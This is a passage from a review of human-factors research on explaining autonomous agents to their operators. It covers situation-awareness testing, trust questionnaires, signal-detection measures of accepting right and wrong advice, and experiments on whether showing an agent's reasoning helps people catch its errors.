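Even the second row overstates how much the explanation helped. People who saw the reward forecast identified the agent that was trying to lose a life about half the time, but their accuracy for the other three agents was close to chance. Only the life-losing agent had negative rewards, so they could recognise it by the minus signs. The description of the next action worked best for the surviving agent, with 46.5% correct. But participants chose "survive" for 36% of all the agents they saw with this explanation, so a preference for that answer accounts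 for some of their success. With the heat map, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that people associated different parts of the screen with each goal than the neural network did.

The video was clearly the most useful, perhaps because it showed what the agent had done in a similar situation rather than because it explained the agent's reasoning. People can infer a goal from behaviour without knowing how the agent makes decisions. Every participant saw an explanation with every question, so we cannot tell how well people would have done with the game screen alone.

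### Stopping the task to ask questions

Someone who can predict an agent's behaviour from a still picture may lose track of it during a changing task. To test people's awareness during a task, researchers often use the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988. The researcher freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screen and asks factual questions about what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The researcher can then check the answers against the actual state of the simulation.

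Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, propose using such questions to evaluate explanations. Their framework ties each kind of explanation to one of Endsley's three stages:

- Perception: what the system did, is doing or has decided.
- Comprehension: why it did so, and how this relates to its goals.
- Projection: what it will do next, what it would do in other circumstances, and what would have to change for a different outcome.

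SAFE-AI's levels resemble those of the SAT model, but the agent's goals are at the second level instead of the first, and the third level adds counterfactuals. Under this scheme, Gyevnar and Towers' goal task tests comprehension, and their next-action and counterfactual tasks test projection.

Sanneman and Shah start from the person's job, whereas the SAT model starts from the agent. A designer lists the person's goals, the decisions each goal requires and the information needed for each decision. The SAGAT questions then test whether the person has that information.

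Sanneman and Shah's example is a rover searching for water on another planet, with an engineer who monitors its health and a scientist who monitors its research. While the rover is driving to a new site, an experimenter could freeze the simulation and ask the engineer how full the battery is (perception), how much power the drive will take (comprehension) and whether enough will remain for the scientific work at the site (projection). A skilled engineer might work out the third answer from the first two, but if there is no time for that, the rover's display should provide the answer directly. The scientist needs different information and would get different questions, so the test could show that the same display works for one of them but not the other.

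SAGAT has a better record than most measures of situation awareness. Moens, Lydon and colleagues reviewed 14 systematic reviews in *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) and recommended SAGAT as current best practice. In one of those reviews, SAGAT detected an expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. Researchers disagree about whether its interruptions affect performance. One review found no harm in the 11 studies it examined for this, but other reviews describe the method as intrusive. Much of the favourable evidence comes from reviews by Endsley, who invented the technique.

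A high SAGAT score is also only a modest sign that someone will perform well. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) re-examined 38 of the papers behind Endsley's estimate of the link between situation awareness and performance. Endsley had averaged only the correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so, which gave 0.46 across measures. Including all 241 reported correlations lowered the estimate to 0.29. The share of the variation in performance that awareness accounts for (the square of the correlation) therefore drops from about 21% to about 8%.

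### Which explanations raise which kind of awareness?

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) used SAGAT to compare explanations of an agent in the building game Minecraft. The agent, which they call a cobot, gathers wood and stone and makes tools while a human player builds a house. It first infers whether the player is building, chopping or crafting, and then chooses its own action. It does both using small decision trees, each with two levels of yes-or-no questions and four possible outcomes.

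In the first study, 48 participants watched about ten minutes of play in each of three conditions, in random order. All three showed the game from both the player's and the agent's point of view. One condition had no explanation. Another added short phrases, such as "Chop Birch Wood", for what the agent inferred the player was doing and what the agent itself was doing. The third showed the full decision trees, with the branches in use highlighted. The video stopped every two minutes for multiple-choice questions, three for each level of awareness.

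The explanations made no significant difference to perception, probably because people could already see what was going on from the two views of the game. The comprehension questions asked what the agent could do and which facts it took into account. People answered these better with the short phrases than with no explanation, and better still with the trees than with the phrases (both p < 0.05). For projection, participants had to predict the agent's next action, say what it would do if the facts were different, and identify the facts that would lead it to take a useful action. Only the trees significantly improved projection scores over no explanation (p < 0.05). The reported F(2,94) = 4.01 implies that the type of explanation accounted for about 8% of the variation in these scores, excluding stable differences between participants.

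The result fits SAFE-AI well. A decision tree shows what would change the agent's current action, whereas a phrase that only states the action does not. But the trees also contained the answers to many of the questions. Someone who remembered that a tree mentioned the stock of wood could name wood as a fact the agent considered, without understanding how the agent used it. The questions about changed facts are better evidence of understanding because participants had to follow a different branch from the one shown.

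The conditions were also favourable to the trees. Paleja and colleagues designed the trees by hand and the agent acted on them, so their fidelity was perfect. A tree that only approximated a neural network might have led people to wrong predictions. Participants only had to watch, and after the first few interruptions they could have anticipated the next, although SAGAT is supposed to stop the task at unpredictable moments. Interruptions can affect performance, so Paleja and colleagues kept the questions separate from actual teamwork and measured how quickly people built the house in a second experiment.

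### Felt and tested understanding

Asking people whether they understand an agent is much easier than writing test questions and establishing the right answers, but it is enough only if people are good judges of their own understanding.

John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, asked people for their opinions and then gave them a test. The system was a loan algorithm, not an autonomous agent. Four groups of 100 French adults imagined it had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. The first group got no explanation. The second saw a points table that let them calculate the decision themselves. The third saw how much each of six facts about them had contributed to the refusal, and the fourth learned what change to the loan's amount or length would have got it approved. The points table came from a simple, transparent model, and the other two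 explanations came from a neural network.

Participants rated whether they understood the algorithm, could change their application to get the loan, and could predict the decision on another application. They then answered two test questions on each point. The ratings in the table are on a scale from 1 to 7, and the test scores are the average number of correct answers out of two.

| | No explanation | Points table | Contribution of each fact | Changes needed |
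|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding: felt | 4.06 | 4.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Understanding: tested | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Changing the application: felt | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Changing the application: tested | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Predicting other decisions: felt | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
| Predicting other decisions: tested | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

Ratings and test scores are on different scales, so they are best compared by how each differed from the group without an explanation. People who saw the contribution of each fact felt significantly better able to change their application than that group did, but scored almost the same on the test. People who learned which changes were needed felt better able to predict other decisions than people with no explanation, but were significantly worse at it. John-Mathews suggests that the explanation drew their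 attention to the amount and length of the loan and away from everything else. The points table was the only explanation that significantly raised all six scores.

With two questions per topic, scores depend heavily on which questions the researcher chose. Someone choosing at random between the two definite answers to each question would average 1.0, but people without an explanation averaged only 0.49 on changing their application. They could answer "I don't know", and one of the right answers was hard to guess because it meant asking for a larger loan (€3,500). The fourth group had seen the thresholds for both amount and length, which gave away the answers, but still averaged only 1.05.

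People's ratings also matched their test results poorly in other experiments. In the Ms. Pac-Man trial, participants' ratings of how well they understood each kind of explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. In the chess experiment, readers of the tactical and the placebic messages did not differ significantly in how they rated the agent's ability to explain, although their puzzle scores differed. In the pension experiment, Shymanski and colleagues found only a weak correlation between satisfaction and test scores. Moens and colleagues report that people's ratings of their own situation awareness mostly do not correlate with their answers to SAGAT questions. These ratings may reflect confidence, workload or how well the task went.

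One possible reason is that the questionnaires ask about the wrong thing. Someone can be satisfied with an agent and know perfectly well that they could not predict it. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a questionnaire that asks specifically about prediction. It has six statements, which people rate from 1 to 7:

- The system behaves predictably, and I can tell what responses it is likely to give.
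- I have seen enough responses to predict its behaviour, and I know from past responses what to expect.
- I can tell the reasons for its decisions, and its behaviour follows a consistent pattern.

Each line paraphrases a pair of statements. The second pair concerns uncertainty that more experience could remove, and the third concerns randomness in the system itself. People answered all three pairs so similarly that Schuff and colleagues recommend averaging the six ratings.

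The scale began as 60 candidate statements, which were narrowed down with the help of experts and interviews. Then 200 people rated a fictional program that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. The program came in five versions, which differed in how many examples people saw and how consistent it was. Average scores differed between the versions as expected, though the scale could distinguish only six of the ten pairs of versions. Its internal consistency, which measures how closely the answers to the statements agree, was 0.96 out of 1.

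A second group of 200 people used a real program that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative. After seeing 20 of its decisions, half of them wrong, they predicted its decisions on new sentences and filled in the questionnaire. The correlation between how predictable the program seemed and how accurately people predicted its decisions was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero.

Schuff and colleagues did find a modest link when they used a statistical model that allowed for curved relationships and held trust and other factors constant. In this model, people who found the program more predictable made somewhat better predictions, while people who trusted it more made worse ones. Trust and perceived predictability tend to rise together, so the two links may partly cancel out in the simple correlation. Even so, the questionnaire is not a substitute for a test.

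The scale also failed to detect random noise that Schuff and colleagues added to the program's calculations. People predicted the program's decisions less accurately but rated it just as predictable. They rated it more predictable when heat maps showed the importance of each word than when bar charts gave the same information, but predicted its decisions no more accurately. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people relied on their own reading of the reviews and mistook this for knowledge of the program. With the coloured shapes, people had no opinions of their own to rely on. An operator who knows the job well may make the same mistake when judging an agent that does it differently.

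A researcher can look for this mistake by asking people how confident they are in each prediction and why they made it, as *Measures for explainable AI* recommends. Towers and colleagues collected confidence ratings and found that participants' accuracy rose with their confidence when they had seen the video, but fell as their confidence rose when they had read a description of the agent's next action.

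## How is trust in an agent measured, and when is it well placed?

People who misjudge what an agent will do can also misjudge when to depend on it. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left navigation to an automated system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Lee and See used both cases in *Trust in automation* (2004) to argue that people can trust automation too much or too little.

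### Attitude and behaviour

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting Plan A or leaving the ship on autopilot. Lee and See link trust to reliance with a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator might believe that the Recommender rarely overlooks rain, trust it for that reason, and so intend to accept its advice.

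Circumstances often prevent people's reliance on an automated system from matching their trust in it. Someone may trust the system but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own ability also affect reliance. An operator with three seconds left might accept Plan A without trusting it, while another might trust it and still redo the calculation out of pride. Some researchers define trust as the act of relying, so they can't distinguish these operators from people whose behaviour matches their attitude.

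Ratings of trust predict reliance to some extent. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, 42 people took advice on manoeuvres from an automated aid and rated their trust in it. The correlation between trust and compliance was 0.59 in the group that saw extra information about the aid's confidence and 0.67 in the group that did not, so trust accounted for about 35% and 45% of the variation in how often people complied. Compliance may also have increased trust, because people who followed the aid could see that it worked.

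### Matching trust to the agent

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. Overtrust can lead to misuse, such as accepting wrong advice, and distrust can lead to disuse, such as rejecting correct advice. Suppose two operators each expect their agent to be right 85% of the time, but one agent is right 75% of the time and the other 95%. The first operator trusts too much and the second too little, so a display that raised both operators' trust would help the second and harm the first.

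Trust also needs to be more than correct on average. An operator who knew that the Recommender was right on three missions out of four, and trusted it exactly that much every time, would not know which recommendations to reject. Lee and See therefore add two requirements. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with the system's capability. Specificity is how closely trust matches the capability of particular functions of the system (functional specificity) or follows changes in capability from moment to moment (temporal specificity). An operator with high temporal specificity would trust the Recommender less on a mission where it had left the rain out of its calculation.

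Even then, the operator should not reject the advice automatically. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the Recommender also made calculation mistakes on 10% of the missions where it proposed the right vehicle. These mistakes were too small, or in the wrong direction, to change which vehicle was better. The researchers included them so that participants had to judge whether an error mattered, rather than simply choosing Plan B whenever they spotted one.

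Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which people base their trust: performance (what the system does and how well it has done it so far), process (how it works), and purpose (why its designers built it). A person who knows only an agent's record has to guess how it will perform in a new situation. A display like the Recommender's graphs adds information about process, which might let the operator anticipate a failure before it shows up in the record. Lee and See also argue that trust based on several kinds of information is more stable than trust based on only one.

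*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore et al., 2023) shows why a change in trust is hard to judge on its own. In the study, 193 students and members of the public did a version of the vehicle task with a Recommender that was either 65% or 90% reliable. People trusted the more reliable version more, as they should. But high reliability also led to more misuse, probably because people checked the advice less. Checking less is a reasonable way to save effort when an agent seldom errs, and users of the more reliable version may still have accepted fewer wrong recommendations in total because it made far fewer errors. The misuse is dangerous mainly where a single error could be disastrous.

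People's general willingness to trust machines predicts misuse even less well. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman measured people's complacency about automation with a questionnaire. When the automation's reliability was constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected only 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further research, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system they are using.

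*Measures for explainable AI* objects to the metaphor of calibration because it treats trust as a single state that settles at an ideal value. The paper argues that people usually hold a mixture of justified and unjustified trust and mistrust. For example, someone may be right to trust an agent's fuel estimates and right to mistrust its handling of weather. Lee and See's idea of functional specificity already allows for this mixture, so the objection applies less to their theory than to experiments that reduce trust to one number.

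### The main questionnaires

Most researchers reduce trust in an agent to one number, or at most two, by asking people to rate a set of statements. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) cites a review that found 30 questionnaires about trust in technology, plus many single-question measures.

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used questionnaire for measuring trust in automated systems. It has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are positive, including "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system". Five are negative, including "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". Many researchers reverse the negative ratings, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and average all 12.

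The questionnaire is popular despite weaknesses in its development. Experts who reviewed that development for *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database's catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction, ticked only six of the 13 items on their checklist. The original paper contains no definition of trust and no test of the questionnaire's validity. Participants in the original study rated single words, and the reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested the finished statements. One statement is "I am familiar with the system", so familiarity with an agent raises a person's trust score even if it has led them to distrust the agent.

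Merritt's six statements, from 2011, are shorter and are common in the vehicle experiments. Gegoff and colleagues' version includes "I trust the Recommender". *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a 2021 review, describes the six statements as custom-made and says they cover trust in general as well as two reasons for it, the agent's ability and its benevolence (acting in the user's interest).

The eight statements in the *Measures for explainable AI* scale come from earlier questionnaires, and people rate each one from 1 to 5. The statements cover, for example, whether they are confident in the tool, whether its outputs are predictable, whether it works quickly and whether they are wary of it. A tool can rate highly on several of these without deserving trust. It can be fast and wrong, or make the same mistake so regularly that its outputs are perfectly predictable. Another statement includes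 the words "I can count on it to be correct all the time". Anyone who understood that the Recommender is wrong on a quarter of missions would have to disagree, and would score lower than someone who had overlooked its errors.

### What the scores leave out

Researchers who write their own trust questions often mix trust with its causes and effects. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot experiment with mostly nurses, averaged three ratings to get its trust score: how much people trusted the recommendation, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it. A display that looked more transparent would raise this score even if people trusted the recommendation no more than before. The researchers separately recorded whether people accepted or rejected each recommendation, so the data on reliance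 do not have this problem.

Established trust questionnaires don't all measure the same thing. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) found that the Jian questionnaire and one that Chancey and colleagues adapted to fit Lee and See's theory measure different constructs. Two experiments using different questionnaires could therefore reach opposite conclusions about "trust" without contradicting each other.

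The Jian questionnaire may even measure two things, trust and distrust. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested it on 1,485 people in the United States, after replacing "system" with "AI". Each person watched one video of a driverless car and one of a chatbot, with one system working perfectly and the other failing. The failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot gave answers such as that the sky is brown. Ratings differed clearly between working and failing systems. The chatbot averaged 4.57 on the positive statements when it answered correctly and 2.00 when it did not. On the negative statements, the averages were 2.31 and 4.81.

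However, the answers did not fit a single scale running from distrust to trust. The correlation between the positive and negative statements was −0.70, whereas Jian and colleagues had reported about −0.95. A statistical model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted much better but still missed one of the three thresholds that Scharowski and colleagues used to judge fit. They advise researchers to report the trust and distrust averages separately.

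A single average can hide important differences between operators. In an invented example, one operator gives every positive statement a 5 and every negative statement a 5, because the agent has been excellent at some tasks and dangerous at others. Another, who has barely used the agent, gives the positive statements a 3 and the negative ones a 2. After reversing the negative ratings, the first operator's average is (7 × 5 + 5 × 3) / 12 = 4.17 and the second's is (7 × 3 + 5 × 6) / 12 = 4.25. The averages are almost identical, but the first operator needs to know which tasks to leave to the agent, while the second needs more experience with it.

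Not everyone accepts that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply respond differently to negative wording. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, 540 people in two studies from January 2023 read about AI systems that performed well or badly, or treated users fairly or unfairly. Their answers also formed two groups, but were consistent enough overall (internal consistency was 0.94 out of 1) that the researchers considered the overall average a valid measure. Reporting separate averages for trust and distrust avoids having to settle the dispute. This is especially useful in research on transparency, because a display that reveals an agent's faults might make people warier without making them less confident in what it does well.

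Both validation studies compared obviously good systems with obviously bad ones, so they do not show that the questionnaire can distinguish an agent that is right 75% of the time from one that is right 85% of the time. Neither study recorded reliance. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* found that trust scores, together with a few other variables, explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intention to follow the system. But participants reported that intention in the same survey and had only read about the system, and people do not always act as they intend.

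Small details of the questionnaire can also affect the scores. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’* (2019) that the Jian questionnaire pushes ratings upwards. Researchers change its wording to suit their agent, which may alter what it measures, but keeping the original wording can be worse. In a pilot test for *Humans vs. Robots*, a 2026 study of pointing gestures, some participants who had watched a human hand took "the system" to mean the stage around it, so the researchers replaced "system" with "arm".

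Rating twelve statements interrupts the work, so researchers usually ask people to do it only at the end of a task. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants rated their trust only twice, once after each block of 100 missions. An average rating at the end cannot show whether trust collapsed after a run of errors and then recovered, or whether people trusted right recommendations more than wrong ones. To make more frequent ratings practical, *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* proposes a version with only three statements, about whether people feel confident in the system, find it reliable and can trust it. In two further studies with 362 people in October 2023, this shorter version distinguished good systems from bad ones much as the full version did.

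More frequent ratings would still not measure calibration directly, because trust scores and reliability have no common unit. An average of 4 out of 5 does not mean that someone expects the agent to be right 80% of the time. Researchers can vary an agent's reliability and see whether trust changes with it, as Gegoff and colleagues did, but they can't identify overtrust from a trust score. They can instead compare whether people relied on the agent on each occasion with whether it was right.

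### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

An agent's recommendation is either right or wrong, and the person either accepts or rejects it. Accepting a right recommendation is a hit, and rejecting a wrong one is a correct rejection. The two possible mistakes are rejecting a right recommendation (a miss) and accepting a wrong one (a false alarm). The hit rate H is the share of right recommendations that the person accepts. The false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong recommendations that the person accepts, so it equals one minus the correct-rejection rate.

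Signal detection theory combines H and F to separate how well people tell right advice from wrong from how readily they accept advice in general. It assumes that each recommendation gives the operator an impression of how sound it is. Right recommendations seem sounder on average, but some wrong ones seem sound too. The operator accepts any recommendation that passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impression that right advice makes and the average impression that wrong advice makes. Response bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between these averages:

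d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means the operator accepts right and wrong advice equally often. A negative c means the operator leans towards accepting advice, and a positive c means the operator leans towards rejecting it. Both formulas assume that the two sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width.

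Take an invented operator who receives 100 recommendations, 75 right and 25 wrong, as in each block of the Recommender experiment. With little disclosure, the operator accepts 60 of the 75 right recommendations and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones. H is 60/75 = 0.80 and F is 10/25 = 0.40. Since z(0.80) = 0.842 and z(0.40) = −0.253,

d′ = 0.842 + 0.253 = 1.095

c = −(0.842 − 0.253) / 2 = −0.294.

With more disclosure, the operator accepts 69 of the right recommendations and still rejects 15 of the wrong ones. H rises to 0.92 (z = 1.405) and F stays at 0.40, so d′ is 1.658 and c is −0.576. The last column of the table shows what a researcher might conclude from each measure alone.

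| Measure | Little disclosure | More disclosure | Conclusion from this measure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 75 | 84 | The operator makes better decisions |
| Recommendations accepted out of 100 | 70 | 79 | The operator relies on the agent more |
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.92 | The operator wastes less good advice |
| Correct-rejection rate | 0.60 | 0.60 | Disclosure makes no difference |
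| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.095 | 1.658 | The operator is better at telling right advice from wrong |
| Response bias (c) | −0.294 | −0.576 | The operator is more inclined to agree |

The conclusions are all true but incomplete, except that the fourth holds only for wrong advice. The person makes nine more correct decisions, all by accepting right advice, but still accepts the agent's wrong advice as often as before. A trust questionnaire would probably also show a rise, and a researcher with no other data might report that the display had improved trust.

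The operator's d′ can rise even when the operator catches no more errors, because a stronger leaning towards acceptance would otherwise let more errors through. If the bias had changed to −0.576 but d′ had stayed at 1.095, the operator would have accepted about 65 right recommendations and rejected only about 12 wrong ones. The operator still rejected 15, so some of the extra information must have helped. If d′ had risen to 1.658 without any change in bias, the operator would have accepted about 65 right recommendations and rejected about 18 wrong ones, for a total of 83 correct decisions instead of 84.

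Which of these results is better depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. In the vehicle task, a miss and a false alarm both result in sending the worse vehicle, so 84 correct decisions are better than 83. On the *Royal Majesty*, a needless check of the ship's position would have taken the crew a few minutes, while missing a failure led to the ship running aground. There, catching three more errors would be worth making one or two more mistakes overall.

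A negative c makes sense when most of the advice is right. If the two mistakes are equally serious, the best value of c is the one that produces the most correct decisions, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of wrong to right advice, divided by d′. For the operator with little disclosure, this is ln(25/75) / 1.095, or about −1.0. That bias would raise the operator's correct decisions from 75 to about 79, but the operator would catch only about eight of the 25 errors instead of 15. Someone who accepted everything would catch no errors and still make 75 correct decisions. Total accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether people are supervising an agent or just going along with it.

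d′ also can't be calculated directly for people who accept everything, because z(1) is infinite. The Recommender experiment therefore replaced any rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of recommendations of that kind. For someone who accepts all 100 recommendations, 75 right and 25 wrong, H becomes 74.5/75 and F becomes 24.5/25. Because 75 and 25 are different, d′ is 0.42 instead of zero, although this person has not distinguished right advice from wrong. If many participants accept everything under one display, part of its apparent advantage in d′ could come from this adjustment.

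Hit rates are not always comparable between experiments either. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants scored a hit whenever they accepted correct advice. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, participants also had to judge correctly whether the information behind the advice was accurate. This stricter definition excludes cases where participants accepted correct advice without noticing that the Recommender had miscalculated.

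A high d′ also doesn't show that a person has made good use of the agent. Someone who ignored the Recommender, worked out the better vehicle unaided and then pressed the matching button could have an excellent d′ without trusting or understanding the program. Researchers can check for this by having people do some missions without the agent. If an operator chooses correctly as often alone as with the Recommender, the advice has not made their decisions more accurate, even if their d′ is high.

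## Does showing an agent's reasoning help people judge its advice?

Researchers began to test this in the mid-2010s with people who supervised simulated vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) asked participants to command a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a planning agent proposed two plans and marked one as its top recommendation. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. At each level, outside information, such as the commander's intent or a piece of intelligence, made the agent's top recommendation wrong on three of the eight missions.

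As transparency increased, participants performed better, trusted the agent more and rated it as more usable. Neither their workload nor their response times increased. Mercado and colleagues contrast this with earlier research, in which transparency improved performance and trust calibration but also increased workload and slowed responses.

Showing an agent's reasons is well suited to revealing errors in which the agent overlooks something the operator knows. If the agent explains that it chose a plan for its speed, and the operator has just read that the commander wants the vehicles to stay hidden, the operator can see what the agent left out without redoing its calculations. The experiment is less informative about how well any one person catches errors, because each participant saw only three at each transparency level.

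*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) tested a similar agent that helped people defend a base with unmanned vehicles. One version showed only the vehicles' positions and proposed routes. A second also showed the agent's reasoning, and a third added the uncertainties in its plans. People performed better with the more transparent versions, and their trust was better calibrated. They did not report significantly more workload, but they took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read.

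The effects of displaying uncertainty are unclear. According to Bhaskara, participants in Mercado and colleagues' experiment reported more trust only when the display included uncertainty, and they rated the agent as more usable. But Stowers and colleagues reported in 2016 that adding uncertainty lowered usability ratings.

### More agreement or better judgement?

The 2024 experiment with the Recommender provides much more data on errors, because each of its 131 students judged 200 recommendations, 50 of which were wrong. After every mission, the students learned whether the Recommender had been right and whether they had. The table shows the averages for the two displays (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024).

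| Measure | Sparser display | Fuller display | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (hit rate) | 86% | 91% | Yes |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% | No |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 | Yes |
| Response bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 | Yes |
| Time per correct decision | 11.67 s | 10.68 s | Yes |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.52 | 4.24 | Yes |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.41 | 2.60 | Yes |
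| Usability (0 to 100) | 57.56 | 61.05 | Yes |

One of the paper's tables swaps the two hit rates, but the direction given here matches its more detailed table and its statistical tests.

At these rates, participants would make about four more correct decisions per 100 missions with the fuller display, 86.5 instead of 82.5. Nearly all of the gain comes from accepting correct advice more often, since they would catch about 18 of the 25 wrong recommendations with either display.

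In 20 practice missions without the Recommender, the students chose the better vehicle about 83% of the time and took about 14 seconds per decision. Advice with the sparser display made them faster but no more accurate. With the fuller display they did somewhat better than in practice, although some of the improvement may have come from experience with the task.

With the fuller display, participants leaned more towards agreeing with the agent (a more negative c), but they were also better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones (a higher d′). If only c had changed, they would have rejected only about 68% of the wrong recommendations. They rejected 73%, so their better discrimination made up for their stronger leaning towards agreement.

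Participants did not agree too readily if the aim was to send the better vehicle as often as possible. The best value of c for that aim was −0.61 with the sparser display and −0.51 with the fuller one, and participants did not reach either value. With the fuller display they accepted about 75 out of 100 recommendations, the same number that were right. But the fuller display did not help people catch more errors, so it would be of little use where following a wrong plan is much worse than ignoring a right one.

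The display's construction may explain why. A missing rain symbol could reveal a mistake, but the program filled in the rest of the display from the same faulty calculation, so it might put the green border around the wrong vehicle's bar and label that vehicle "better" in the table. The display therefore gave participants new evidence against the advice if they compared the symbols with the map, but appeared to support the advice if they only glanced at the borders and labels. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft did not record where participants looked, so their data cannot confirm this explanation.

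The increase in trust was small, and both averages were below the scale's midpoint of 3. On average, participants mildly disagreed with statements expressing trust in the Recommender, yet they accepted more than 70% of its recommendations.

### Stated confidence

The Recommender's confidence statements made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload, trust or usability. Participants who saw them told right recommendations from wrong ones about as well as those who did not (d′ of 1.98 and 1.99). But the wording of the statements changed how readily participants agreed. When a statement said "highly" rather than "somewhat" confident, they accepted more of the right recommendations (91% compared with 87%), rejected fewer of the wrong ones (64% compared with 74%) and decided faster. Their d′ was about the same in both cases.

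Checking the recommendations was worthwhile when the Recommender was only somewhat confident. In each block of 100 missions, it was somewhat confident on 50 and right on 30 of those. Participants made about 41 correct decisions on these missions, about 11 more than if they had accepted every recommendation. The Recommender was highly confident on the other 50 missions and right on 45. Participants made about 44 correct decisions on those, so they would have done just as well by accepting every recommendation.

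Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft found no interaction between the two kinds of information. They had expected a "somewhat" confident recommendation to prompt people to study the graphs, which would have made the fuller display more useful on those missions. They suggest that confidence statements might be more useful to operators who have other tasks to do at the same time and so have to choose what to check.

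The advice's reliability at each level of confidence also matters. Pilots benefited from confidence information in a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, but their aid was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low, so they could improve their decisions by rejecting all such advice without examining it. The same strategy would have failed with the Recommender, which was right on 60% of the missions where it was less confident.

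### When people check less

In some experiments, transparency made people worse at catching errors. In one, published by Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues in 2021, participants managed several unmanned vehicles with an automated adviser. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, greater transparency made these participants more inclined to agree, less likely to reject wrong advice and less able to tell right advice from wrong. Participants in the Recommender experiment also became more inclined to agree, but they got better at telling right advice from wrong, which offset this.

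One possible reason is that people take a detailed explanation as a sign that they needn't check the advice. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, measured directly how much people checked. Participants assigned unmanned vehicles to missions on the advice of a decision aid, and could verify the advice with a calculator for a small financial penalty. The group with the more transparent aid used the calculator less. Its decisions were no more accurate than the other group's, and its workload was about the same.

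Loft and colleagues count the reduction in checking as a benefit, which is reasonable where checking costs money and accuracy does not suffer. But the explanations took the place of an independent check, which would be harmful if the explanations were misleading. People still checked with the calculator more often on missions where a mistake would have worse consequences for them. They also rejected more of the wrong advice on those missions, but their workload was higher.

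*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studied complacency, measured partly by how often people accepted wrong recommendations. Participants supervised a convoy made up of their own vehicle, an unmanned ground vehicle and a drone, while also looking out for threats. When something appeared on the map along the convoy's route, an agent called RoboLeader might suggest a detour, and the participant decided whether to take it. Messages from a commander confirmed whether there was activity on the main route.

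In the first of two experiments, participants had information about the main route but none about the detour. Access to RoboLeader's reasoning made them less complacent. But a third group, who also saw how old the agent's information was, were more complacent than the group that saw only the reasoning, performed worse, and had less well calibrated trust. Wright and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. An operator who learns that a report is several hours old has reason to doubt it but cannot tell whether the situation has changed since. Some people may have simply left the decision to RoboLeader.

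In the second experiment, the map showed events on both routes, so participants could compare the routes without RoboLeader's help. Seeing its reasoning had little effect on complacency, and individual characteristics such as spatial ability mattered more. Explanations may therefore help most when they supply facts that the operator cannot get elsewhere. The Recommender's operators could see all the relevant facts on the map, and the fuller display added information about how the program used those facts.

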